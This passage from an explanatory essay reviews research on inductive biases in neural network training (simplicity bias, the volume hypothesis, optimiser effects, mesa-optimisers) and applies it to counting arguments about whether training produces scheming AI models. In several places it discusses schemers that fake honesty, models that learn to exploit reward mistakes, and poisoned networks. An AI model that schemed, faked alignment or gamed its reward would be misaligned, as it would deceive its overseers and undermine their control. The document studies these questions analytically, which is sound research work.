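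If a simulator is differentiable, a program can calculate the exact gradient of the loss with respect to the policy's weights by multiplying the derivatives of all the steps together. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, tried this with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The loss was a smooth function of the weights over a few steps but became jagged over more. Averaging over the policy's random choices made it smooth again, but the variance of the calculated gradients still grew exponentially with the number of steps.

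They explain this with a curve that consists of a wide bowl and small ripples:

*l*(*x*) = (*x*/10)² + 0.1 + 0.1 sin(*wx*/π).

The ripples never rise more than 0.1 above the bowl, but their slope grows in proportion to *w*. Averaging the heights of nearby points quickly reveals the bowl, but averaging their slopes means cancelling large positive numbers against large negative ones. The error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so if individual slopes are around 2⁵⁰ and the bowl's slope is around 1, estimating the bowl's slope would take about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, samples.

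Metz and colleagues failed to train Ant with gradients calculated through 400 steps, despite an extensive search for good settings. Clipping the gradients, which limits their size, did not help. Cutting the calculation into shorter pieces worked for a narrow range of lengths. When the pieces were too short, the robot lunged forward a little way and stopped, because the gradient left out the later consequences of its actions. Shrinking the policy's starting weights to a hundredth of their size stopped the gradients from exploding, so the explosion depended on the policy as well as the physics.

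PPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, easily outperformed all these attempts. Algorithms of this type learn from the scores of randomly chosen actions, so they only need derivatives of the policy's action probabilities and don't have to differentiate through the environment. If each action contributes a similar amount of noise, the variance of the gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions.

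The same reasoning applies to language-model agents that learn from rewards for sampled text and tool calls. One score for a run of 1,000 actions is noisy evidence of which actions were good, and a chaotic environment can make the score hard to predict. But the gradient estimate does not contain a product of 1,000 environment derivatives, so the explosion that Metz and colleagues measured is not a reason to expect such training to fail.

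### What random exploration does to the landscape

Trying random actions also changes the objective, since the agent optimises its average score over a range of actions. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) shows that adding normally distributed noise to actions blurs the landscape as heat spreads through a metal bar. Noise with standard deviation σ multiplies a ripple of frequency *k* by e^(−*k*²σ²/2). With σ = 0.05, a ripple of frequency 100 shrinks to about four millionths of its height, while one of frequency 1 shrinks by about a tenth of a per cent. Policy gradient methods can therefore find a direction of improvement even if the original objective has no gradient.

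But blurring the objective may move its best point. Wang and colleagues trained a hopping robot to stand, with five runs at each of four noise levels. Training was stable with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.5, but went badly at 0.005, where the landscape remained jagged, and at 5, where the noise had blurred away the solution. Lowering the noise during training doesn't remove this conflict, because recovering the sharp landscape from the blurred one is like running heat flow backwards, which makes tiny errors enormous.

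The problem was worse for a small simulated aircraft with two propellers. It stays level only if both propellers push equally hard, so good policies form a narrow spike in the landscape. When Wang and colleagues started training at the best policy, performance collapsed after one round of updates and never recovered, because the blurring had removed the spike. If a flexible policy depended on such exact coordination, exploration could make training lose it even after finding it.

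### Learning to predict a chaotic system

The problem is stricter for a network that has to imitate a chaotic system, because its own dynamics must become chaotic too. For recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which feed their state back into themselves at every step, *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) concludes that gradients through time must then explode, and that a special architecture can't easily prevent this. Metz and colleagues similarly note that the LSTM, a recurrent design with more stable gradients, loses the ability to model chaotic relationships in exchange for that stability.

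Changing the training procedure works better. In teacher forcing, the trainer replaces the network's state with one inferred from the data, either at every step or at intervals. *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023) mixes the two instead:

new state = (1 − *a*) × network's state + *a* × state inferred from data.

The mixing multiplies the derivative at each step by 1 − *a*. If differences double at every step, *a* = 1/2 cancels the growth. More generally, *a* should be about 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the system's largest Lyapunov exponent. The paper shows that the right *a* completely removes the explosion. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) notes that *a* can be chosen from this exponent. *Double projection for reconstructing dynamical systems* (2025) still uses the method as its state-of-the-art comparison for deterministic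 systems.

Networks can therefore learn chaotic systems by gradient descent, so chaos does not always make a function unlearnable. The trained networks can still drift when they run on their own. *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* (2026) tested five methods on a standard chaotic model, comparing the Lyapunov exponents of the learned systems with the true ones. Calculating the exponents along the true trajectory instead of the learned one reduced the error by between 89% and almost 100%, so much of the error came from the networks visiting the wrong states.

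Teacher forcing needs a record of the right states, which an agent has when it learns by imitating demonstrations but not when it must discover a new plan.

### A chaotic world does not require a chaotic policy

In discussions of whether an agent is trainable, "chaotic" may describe the environment, the policy or the loss. An environment is chaotic if small disturbances grow exponentially without control. A policy is chaotic, in a looser sense, if nearby observations lead to unrelated actions, as in a random network deep in the chaotic phase. The loss is chaotic if neighbouring settings of the weights give unrelated scores. Poole and colleagues describe a related effect, "weight chaos", in which the function a deep network computes changes rapidly as its weights change.

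None of these guarantees the others. The aircraft has a spiked landscape, although neither its physics nor its linear control rule is chaotic. The double pendulum is chaotic, yet Wang and colleagues took 50 rounds to train a linear rule that balanced it upright. They started from a policy that failed but was close to one that worked. The hopping robot's landscape was fractal around the initial policy and smooth around the trained one, because the trained policy made the robot's motion stable.

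The logistic map shows how a policy can do this. Suppose an agent wants to hold *x* at 3/4, where 4*x*(1 − *x*) also equals 3/4. Without intervention, a small deviation *d* becomes about −2*d* after one step. If the agent adds 1.5*d* to the result at each step, the deviation becomes about −0.5*d* instead, and the Lyapunov exponent falls from ln 2 to −ln 2. This works for any deviation of up to 0.1, and the agent can wait until the map brings *x* that close. Any multiplier between 1 and 3 also works if *x* is close enough to 3/4.

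Many ways of keeping options open may be of this kind, since staying in operation often means correcting disturbances before they grow. A chaotic environment would then make the loss landscape rough around bad policies without making good policies complicated. Training could still fail to get from a bad policy to a good one, and with the double pendulum it had a favourable starting point.

Chaos is a more serious obstacle when an agent must act early and cannot correct itself later. An optimal agent that knew the logistic map's exact state could choose almost any value 50 steps ahead by shifting the starting point by a few times 10⁻¹⁵. In theorems about optimal agents, all those values count as options. But a learner that gets the shift slightly wrong receives an unrelated result, so rewarding a particular value gives it almost nothing to learn from, much as with the password. The training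 retargetability criterion may therefore hold for outcomes that an agent can reach through repeated correction, and fail for those that depend on a single exact shift.

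## Position three: the bias of training decides, not the count

Training can hardly reach some functions, such as parities of many inputs or exact shifts of a chaotic map. According to position three, training finds some kinds of reachable function far more often than others, however many there are of each kind. Much of the evidence comes from untrained networks with random weights.

### Random weights do not give random functions

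Valle Pérez and colleagues did this with the small network described earlier, whose seven yes/no inputs allow 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They sampled up to ten billion random settings of the weights and recorded the function each one computed. Some functions appeared many times, whereas if all functions were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats.

The function at rank *r*, counting from the most common, had a probability of about 1/(89*r*), where 89 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. By this rule, about 1.1% of random networks compute the most common function, and the rarest has a probability of about 3 in 10⁴¹. Most of this range of about 39 orders of magnitude is extrapolated, because ten billion draws are enough to sample only the more common functions. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made very little difference.

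The rule also implies that the million most common functions account for only about 16% of random networks, and that it takes roughly the top 10¹⁹ to account for half. A random network therefore usually computes a function that is individually very rare, even though common functions are greatly over-represented.

To explain which functions are common, Valle Pérez and colleagues use a bound from algorithmic information theory:

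*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*a K*(*f*) + *b*).

*P*(*f*) is the probability that random weights compute the function *f*. *K*(*f*) is an estimate of the length in bits of the shortest description of *f*, since no algorithm can calculate the exact length. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of description halves the upper bound on a function's probability, so 20 extra bits lower it by a factor of about a million.

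The bound applies if the rule that turns weights into functions is simple and many weight settings give the same function. Any bias must stay within this upper limit, but the bound does not prove that networks are biased. A function with a short description, such as parity, may still be rare.

In the experiment, all the common functions had low complexity, which Valle Pérez and colleagues measured by how much repetition a compression method finds in a function's list of 128 answers. A function's probability also correlated with the length of the shortest logical formula for it and with how easily its output changes when an input changes. These measures do not always agree. The correlations count somewhat against Belrose's doubt that the simplicity of networks is related to Kolmogorov complexity, but they rest on rough estimates of that complexity.

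A bias towards simple functions helps only if the function to be learned is simple. The same network generalised worse as its target became more complex, and it did badly on random targets, which make up nearly all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that real problems are highly structured, so they belong to the small minority that the network learns well.

### A guarantee that depends on probability instead of number

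A theorem from learning theory, known as a PAC-Bayes bound, shows how much such a bias could achieve. Suppose we draw networks at random and keep only those that label all *m* training examples correctly. If *P*(*S*) is the probability that a random network does so, the expected error *ε* of the networks we keep satisfies

−ln(1 − *ε*) ≤ [ln(1/*P*(*S*)) + ln(2*m*/*δ*)] / (*m* − 1),

except with probability *δ*, which we can make small. The number of functions that fit the data does not appear in the formula. What matters is how much probability random weights give to the right labels.

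If all labellings of 10,000 examples into two classes were equally likely, *P*(*S*) would be 2^(−10,000), or about 10^(−3,010). The theorem would then guarantee only an error of at most about 50%, which is no better than flipping a coin. For a convolutional network (a standard design for images) that sorts handwritten digits into two groups, Valle Pérez and colleagues obtained a guarantee of at most 13.4%, and the actual error was 2.3%. Their guarantee implies that the correct labels had a probability of about 10^(−620). That is far too small for random drawing to find them, but more than 10^2,000 times the probability they would have if all labellings were equally likely.

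The guarantee is weaker for harder images. On small colour photographs, it guaranteed an error of at most 48.5%, while the actual error was 32.0%. Applying it to ordinary training also requires assuming that SGD chooses among the functions that fit the training data roughly as random drawing does.

### Does SGD behave like random drawing?

The distribution of functions before training is called the prior. Training data rule out functions that give wrong answers but do not change the relative probabilities of the rest, so if one function was a thousand times as likely as another before training and both fit the data, it is still a thousand times as likely afterwards. The new probability of a function *f* that fits is *P*(*f*)/*P*(*S*), where *P*(*S*) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. This new probability is called the Bayesian posterior.

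In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested whether SGD finds functions with these probabilities. In the main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers to tell odd from even digits using 10,000 images. They treated each pattern of answers to 100 test images as a separate function, which gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, functions that fit the training data. They trained the network a million times, each time from new random weights, and counted how often each function appeared. For comparison, they drew a million samples from the posterior, using the Gaussian process description that Belrose later suggested for counting schemers.

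The same few dozen functions made up 90% of the results under both SGD and the posterior. Their probabilities under the two usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although an average function had a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. If every function that fits the training data were equally likely, the chance of three errors or fewer on the 100 test images would be about one in 10²⁵.

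The agreement was less exact but still held for other networks, a set of film reviews and several variants of SGD. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the main bias is present before training starts, and that the choice of optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) has a secondary effect.

This result may not extend to an AI system's goals, for two reasons. The comparison uses a Gaussian process, which describes infinitely wide networks, rather than random weights in the network they trained. More importantly, the experiment counts two networks as the same function if they agree on the 100 test images, however differently they behave elsewhere. It therefore cannot show whether training favours one of two models that behave alike on familiar inputs and differently on unfamiliar ones, as an honest model and a schemer might.

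Changing the prior is a better test of whether it causes generalisation. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) report in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) found that pushing a network towards the chaotic phase weakens its bias towards simple functions and harms its generalisation. Larger random weights can put a network in that phase without changing the set of functions it can express, so a count over functions would predict no difference.

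### The volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis holds that networks that generalise well fill more of the region of weight space where the training loss is low, so any reasonable search will probably end up at one of them. In *Loss landscapes are all you need* (2022), Chiang and colleagues tested this with a method they called guess and check. They repeatedly drew random weights and kept any network that labelled every training example correctly. They reported that these networks generalised about as well as SGD-trained networks with a similar loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights.

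Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the similarity to a poor choice of starting weights. Their network had to tell handwritten 0s from 7s after seeing only 16 images. They collected 2,000 networks by each method:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had used | 83.6% |
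| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Weights between −1 and 1 make the network's outputs very large. Once the network labels every example correctly, the loss is already close to zero, so the gradient almost vanishes and training effectively stops. The size of the outputs does not affect guess and check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number changes that size but not the chosen label. When Peleg and Hein used networks found by guess and check as starting points for SGD, nearly all of these networks improved.

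How much of the improvement we attribute to the architecture depends on how we measure it. Random guessing would give an error of 50%, guess and check reduced this to 17.2%, and SGD reduced it to 3.7%. The first reduction is larger in percentage points, but the second is larger as a ratio.

Peleg and Hein also varied the network's width and depth. Widening the network improved SGD's results but hardly affected guess and check, so they attribute the benefit to SGD. Adding layers generally made guess and check worse, and made SGD either worse or no different, which suggests that the architecture was responsible. These findings come from tasks with two classes and at most 32 training examples. If the network's answers are like coin flips, each additional example roughly doubles the number of guesses needed, so larger experiments quickly become impractical.

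Pakman and colleagues noticed that Yang and colleagues (2026) had reached the opposite conclusion with more data. Yang's team used methods from molecular physics to estimate how many weight settings lead to each level of performance. In many of their tasks, typical settings with low training loss generalised at least as well as networks trained by carefully tuned SGD.

Pakman and colleagues explored the range in between using networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Their method takes a random walk through the possible weight settings. Each time the walk visits a combination of training and test accuracy, the method lowers the chance of returning to it. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the accumulated adjustments show how many settings produce each combination. The longest run took 645 hours.

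They compared three networks on two ten-class image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The table gives SGD's test accuracy minus the most common test accuracy among all parameter settings that fit the training data, in percentage points.

| Images and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, basic | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| Digits, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
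| Digits, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Clothing, basic | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Clothing, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Clothing, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

SGD's lead shrank in all six cases between 30 and 300 examples, but in only three between 300 and 600. In the other three it grew by about one point or less, well within the variation between training runs. Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's own bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture increasingly determines the outcome as data grow.

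The lead may shrink partly because it is measured in percentage points, and both methods approach 100% as data increase. Pakman and colleagues also ran gradient descent with all the examples in every step. With the basic network on digits, random settings made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent after 30 examples and 2.2 times as many after 600. This ratio rose for all three networks on digits and fell for all three on clothing. Binary weights and 600 examples are also far from the conditions in which developers train language models.

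Neither side in this dispute supports a count that treats every function as equally likely. But which side is right affects whether researchers could repair the counting argument by measuring weight space, as Hubinger would like to do. If volume determines the outcome, the share of low-loss weight space that schemers occupy would be a good estimate of how likely training is to produce one. Even a perfect measurement of that share could be misleading if SGD adds a strong bias of its own.

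### One in 10 to the power of 360 million

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured the volume of the region around each trained network's weights in which the network's outputs change by no more than a set amount. They moved away from the trained weights in many random directions and found how far they could go in each before leaving the region. They then used these distances to estimate the probability that random starting weights would fall inside it.

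For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimate is

1 / 10^(3.6 × 10⁸),

or one in a number with 360 million zeros. This is equivalent to about 1.2 billion bits of information, or nearly 40 bits per weight. The true probability may be considerably higher, because the method tends to underestimate volumes and nobody knows by how much.

Gradient descent still produced this model, so a tiny chance of drawing a function at random is no evidence that training cannot reach it. A language model receives useful gradients throughout training, unlike a network learning a parity. The volume hypothesis depends only on the *relative* sizes of regions with low loss.

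Scherlis and Belrose think the strong version of the hypothesis, in which training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false for real networks, because gradient descent does not spread evenly even within one low-loss region. They prefer a weaker version, in which the chance of ending up in a region is proportional to its volume, regardless of how training behaves inside it. Their results are consistent with this version but do not measure how often training reaches each region.

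Pakman and colleagues have a different reservation. They argue that the greater volume of good networks cannot be a basic explanation, because whether a network generalises well depends on the test data as well as on the network. They regard the greater volume as a consequence of the bias towards simple functions.

### Poisoned networks

If volume matters, networks that fit the training data but fail on new data should occupy less volume than networks that succeed on both. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced such failing networks by rewarding wrong answers on a separate set of examples, a method called "poisoning".

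Scherlis and Belrose compared a poisoned image classifier, which had 3.4 million weights, with a normally trained one. The poisoned network ended up with the smaller volume, even when they measured volume using images not used in the poisoning. For much of training its volume was larger, because the extra poisoning term slowed its learning. The order reversed after about 30,000 steps, when the loss on the poison examples and the loss on ordinary new images also diverged sharply.

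Gradient descent easily reaches such networks when the loss rewards failure, but ordinary training doesn't find them, as position three predicts. This is evidence against explaining good generalisation by limits on what gradient descent can reach.

The poisoning results also suggest that position three offers only limited reassurance. When the loss favoured bad solutions, training found them despite the bias against them. If training accidentally rewards an unwanted behaviour, the network may therefore learn it even if the solutions that produce it occupy a small volume. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates could eventually help detect scheming, but their experiments test only poor generalisation.

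### The bias depends on the optimiser

Most of this evidence concerns SGD and its close relatives. Developers now also use Muon, a faster optimiser that DeepSeek adopted for its V4 model. The gradient for one layer of a network is a table of numbers that can be split into separate patterns of change, some strong and some weak. Ordinary gradient descent moves mainly along the strong patterns, whereas Muon makes all the patterns about equally strong before each step.

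In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath argue that Muon speeds up training by removing a form of simplicity bias. They compare it with gradient descent in a linear network that starts from small weights. Gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one after another, and a pattern of strength *s* takes time proportional to 1/*s*. A simplified version of Muon learns all the patterns at the same rate and completes each in time proportional to √*s*. If one pattern is four times as strong as another, gradient descent learns it in a quarter of the time the weaker one takes, while simplified Muon needs twice as long for it.

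The choice of optimiser can affect what a network learns as well as how fast. In one experiment, two networks, one trained with SGD and one with simplified Muon, had to translate from seven input formats to seven output formats. The underlying task was the same for every pair of formats, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs. Both networks learned those 14 perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right answers for the other 35, while the Muon network had memorised each training pair separately and failed on most of the others.

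Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar contrast in a small transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When they tested it on steps of −2, the version trained with SGD did nearly as well as on steps of 2, but the version trained with Muon did badly.

These results need not conflict with the finding that the optimiser has only a secondary effect. Mingard and colleagues tested optimisers closer to SGD, on images similar to those in training, whereas Dragutinović and colleagues tested combinations that training had left out. Optimisers that give nearly the same results on familiar inputs may therefore lead to different behaviour on unfamiliar ones, which is the kind of difference that counting arguments about goals concern. However, the Muon experiments used toy tasks, and Dragutinović and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to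 train very large models with plain SGD, so the comparison can't yet be made on the models where it would matter most.

### Simple features can be the wrong ones

A bias towards simplicity can also lead a network to rely on the wrong feature. Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to images of handwritten digits, and its position revealed the correct digit. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied mainly on the digit's shape and did better than the Muon optimiser on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright enough, SGD relied mainly on the pixel instead, and Muon did better on images without it.

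Designers can adjust the bias too. In image models it often appears as a low-frequency bias, meaning the model responds more to gradual changes across an image than to fine detail. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, measured this bias in CLIP models, which match images with text. They blended either the gradual or the fine component of one image into another and recorded how much the model's output changed.

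One model was 1.59 times as sensitive to the gradual component as to the fine one. Replacing its ReLU units with smoother ones raised this ratio to 2.42. A larger model of the same type was more sensitive to the fine component, with a ratio of 0.57, and smoother units raised it to 1.34. An older measure of simplicity did not change consistently in either model. Models with a stronger low-frequency bias did better on images that differed from the training data, but those with a weaker bias were more robust to small image changes designed to cause errors.

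### The preference shifts with the amount of data

Even with a fixed design and optimiser, the favoured solution can change as training data accumulate. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating learning as compression. To transmit the labels of *N* examples to someone who already has the images, one can send a predictive rule followed by corrections for its mistakes. The total cost in bits is

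*L*(*p*) + *N* × *c*(*p*),

where *L*(*p*) is the length of the rule *p* and *c*(*p*) is the average number of bits per example needed to correct it. The best rule is the one with the lowest total.

Suppose that a network must classify digits that also differ in colour and carry small watermarks. The colours and watermarks help to predict the label in the training data but may be useless elsewhere. With made-up costs, the comparison might look like this:

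| Rule uses | Length of rule | Correction per example | Cheapest when *N* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 bits | 0.5 bits | below 3,000 |
| Shape of the digit | 1,000 bits | 0.2 bits | 3,000 to 90,000 |
| Shape and watermark | 10,000 bits | 0.1 bits | above 90,000 |

Adding training data first rules out a crude shortcut and later makes an elaborate one worth learning. Only the rule learned in between would work reliably in a new setting.

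Marty and colleagues tested the two switches separately with trained networks. Across different levels of noise and numbers of watermarks, the predicted switching points correlated with the observed ones at 0.976. The researchers estimated the length of a rule from how quickly a network learned it when no other feature was useful. The theory therefore uses how quickly a network learns each feature alone to predict which one it will rely on, but it does not explain why some features are learned faster.

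For schemers, this reasoning makes the size of the training set less important than it first appears. Training eventually favours the watermark rule as the data grows, because that rule predicts the training labels better. A schemer that gets exactly the same reward as an honest model gains no such advantage from more data, so only the length of the rule would separate them. But if people sometimes reward the wrong behaviour, a model that has learned to predict their mistakes would get more reward, and with enough data that advantage could outweigh its extra complexity.

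### Does "simplicity" explain anything?

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, question whether simplicity explains why networks generalise. Classical learning theory links simplicity to generalisation, but the simplicity is that of a whole class of models. If a class is too limited to fit arbitrary data, a model from it that fits a large training set will probably do almost as well on new data. This holds whether or not the world is simple, and even if every model in the class is complicated.

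Modern networks can fit random labels, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them. Researchers instead say that training is biased towards simple individual models. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to good generalisation. They also doubt that this simplicity is a stable property, because the length of a description depends on the language used. Counting parameters doesn't solve the problem, since Boué's one-parameter formula can fit any dataset. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the world look like a familiar principle of good method.

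The PAC-Bayes bound partly meets this objection, because its guarantee is not stated in terms of simplicity. It requires only that a network with random weights has a high enough probability of producing the correct training labels, and researchers can estimate that probability. But the bound doesn't explain why networks should favour the labels found in the real world. Valle Pérez and colleagues answer that real problems are structured, which is the kind of assumption that Sterkenburg and colleagues want researchers to defend.

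The same objection applies to claims about goals. One can call schemers simple because their goals are easy to specify, or honest models simple because they need less reasoning. But neither claim is a reason to expect that type of model unless one also shows that the architecture, optimiser and data favour that kind of simplicity.

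## First point of dispute: is a flexible policy a complicated one?

A policy that can serve many goals has to respond well in very many situations. If a network could do this only by storing a huge table of special cases, both learnability limits and simplicity bias would count against flexible policies. Learning one entry would not help with the next, and only a tiny share of weight settings would compute the whole table. But the same behaviour might come from a short program with a model of the world, a search procedure and a goal. Then a bias towards short descriptions could favour a flexible policy over a rigid one.

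The dispute is mainly about policies that someone can redirect to many goals, because a policy that only keeps options open can be as simple as staying near a motorway junction.

### A maze solved by table and by search

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal in a maze of 11 × 11 squares, with walls between some neighbouring squares. The agent and the goal can be on any two different squares, which gives 121 × 120 = 14,520 combinations. A table of the best move for each combination (up, down, left or right) needs two bits per entry, or 29,040 bits in total.

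Alternatively, the agent can use a breadth-first search, which starts at the goal and numbers squares by their distance from it in steps, nearest first, until it reaches the agent. The agent then moves to a neighbouring square with a lower number. Suppose the code for this takes 300 characters, or 2,400 bits. The maze has 220 places where a wall could stand, so storing its layout takes another 220 bits.

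| Task | Table | Search program | Squares searched per move, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 × 11 maze, one fixed goal | 240 bits | 2,627 bits | 121 |
| 5 × 5 maze, any goal | 1,200 bits | 2,440 bits | 25 |
| 11 × 11 maze, any goal | 29,040 bits | 2,620 bits | 121 |
| 100 × 100 maze, any goal | 200 million bits | 22,200 bits | 10,000 |
| Every 11 × 11 layout, any goal | 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits | 2,400 bits | 121 |

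In the last row, the agent can see the layout, so the program does not have to store it. The search program is far shorter than the lookup table when goals and mazes vary, but the lookup table is shorter for a single goal or a very small maze. The lookup table is also faster, since it needs only one lookup per move.

These figures depend on a programming language that provides loops. Many networks have no loops within a single pass, so each repetition of a search step needs its own weights. Carlsmith distinguishes the length of the code needed to rewrite a network's algorithm from the number of parameters the network uses to run it. The maze figures measure code length, but the number of parameters is closer to what gradient descent works with.

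### The case for compactness

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known argument that training favours search. It calls a trained model a mesa-optimiser if the model itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Such a model is a compressed form of the policy it carries out, because training has to encode only how to find good actions. If training is biased towards short descriptions, it may therefore produce a model that can solve all mazes even when trained on only one.

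With the figures above, that would take a very long maze. A list of turns costs two bits per turn, so a 2,400-bit search program is shorter only if the route has more than 1,200 turns. Variety in the training tasks is a more plausible reason for search to pay off, and Hubinger and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Training has a total of *P* bits of "optimisation power" to spend on *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend *f*(*x*) of this on building a search procedure that contributes *x* bits in whatever situation the model meets. Each situation then receives

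(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

instead of *P*/*N*, so search is worthwhile once *N* exceeds *f*(*x*)/*x*. If a search procedure costs 500,000 bits to build and contributes 50, for example, it pays off with more than 10,000 situations.

Real situations have a lot in common, so a rule of thumb learned in one often helps in others, and the true threshold may be much higher. Hubinger and colleagues also note that gradient descent must be able to reach the search procedure. If a large part of the procedure must be in place before performance improves, training may never produce it.

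In arguments about schemers, the saving is supposed to come from the schemer's goal, which can be very simple. Carlsmith estimates how large this saving could be. If a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its parameters to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer must understand honesty to fake it. A goal only has to point to a concept the model already has. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, a pointer needs no more than 50 bits on average, so a typical intended goal might take about 50 more parameters than the simplest possible goal.

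The reason for a simplicity bias that Carlsmith finds most convincing is that simplicity frees capacity for other uses. If that is its only benefit, saving 50 parameters in a trillion hardly matters. But in a count over programs, saving 50 bits gives an advantage of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, unless the extra machinery for scheming cancels it. Carlsmith also notes the odd implication that, if training selected very strongly for simple goals, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen because that goal happened to be the simplest.

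### How training moves from simple policies to complex ones

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, explain when a learner should favour a simple policy over one that performs better. They measure performance by regret, the gap between a policy's average score and the best possible average. They measure complexity by the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how fast the region of good weight settings around a policy shrinks as the standard for "good" becomes stricter. Roughly, cutting the allowed extra regret to a tenth shrinks the region's volume by a factor of 10^λ. Simple policies have a low λ, so they fill more of weight space.

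For an idealised learner that has seen *n* episodes, they prove that the preferred region is the one with the lowest value of approximately

*nG* + λ ln *n*,

where *G* is the regret. The regret term grows in proportion to *n*, but the complexity term grows only with its logarithm. A simple policy can therefore win early on, before a more complex policy with lower regret overtakes it. If two policies differ by 98 in λ and by 0.1 in regret, the switch comes after about 9,000 episodes. If they differ by only 0.01 in regret, it comes after about 114,000.

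The experiment used a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an open grid of 11 × 11 squares. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of training episodes and on a random square in the rest. The network typically passed through three stages, and Elliott and colleagues estimated λ in each stage for 25 trained networks:

| What the mouse does | Average estimate of λ |
|---|---|
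| Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

Regret fell sharply at each transition while λ rose. The policy that can reach any goal was therefore the most complex, as critics of the compactness argument would expect. But it was only 2.6 times as complex as the corner-seeking policy, although there are 121 times as many combinations of mouse and cheese positions when the cheese isn't confined to the corner. The network evidently didn't learn each combination separately. The estimate of λ also fell gradually during the final stage, while behaviour hardly changed, which suggests that training was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. However, the grid has no internal walls, so a policy can reach the cheese just by comparing its position with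 the mouse's. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether training would find a search procedure.

Elliott and colleagues suggest that instrumental convergence could work in a similar way. Acquiring resources may be a common part of successful behaviour across many training environments, and may be simpler to represent than a separate policy for each one. A learner could then favour resource-seeking even though tailored policies would score better. Elliott and colleagues have not tested this, and their formula implies that the tailored policies would win with enough training. A simple habit of acquiring resources would keep options open but would not be easy to redirect. How closely gradient descent follows the idealised learner is still an open question.

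### What a goal slot would cost

The short program in the maze example keeps its goal separate from its search procedure, so changing one entry redirects the whole policy. Belrose and Pope doubt that gradient descent would produce such a "goal slot". In the passage they quote in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Millidge explains that full separation is inefficient because the system has to learn and keep information that is useless for its present goal but might serve another. It also has to forgo shortcuts that work only for the present goal, including stored answers to recurring problems. Belrose and Pope add that engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling one from separately trained, reusable parts.

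The maze figures support this for an agent with a single goal, which needs only a 240-bit table. The argument is weaker for a system that receives a different task in every conversation, because training then rewards a general ability to pursue whatever goal it is given. But those goals are instructions in the input, whereas counting arguments concern a goal of the model's own, which need not vary during training. Pressure to follow many instructions could therefore produce general planning ability without a slot for the model's own final goal.

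Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit objective inside a system may not describe what the whole system does. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many possible operation plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit and picks the safest. If the planner considered more plans, it would find ones that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. It would not start blackmailing the hospital into cancelling surgery. The planner's behaviour depends on both the score and the plans the language model proposes. This is a thought experiment about a limited search method, and a planner with a better model of the world might behave differently.

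### Speed and sudden changes of behaviour

Search shortens a policy's description but requires more computation. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on description length to favour mesa-optimisers and a penalty on running time to disfavour them.

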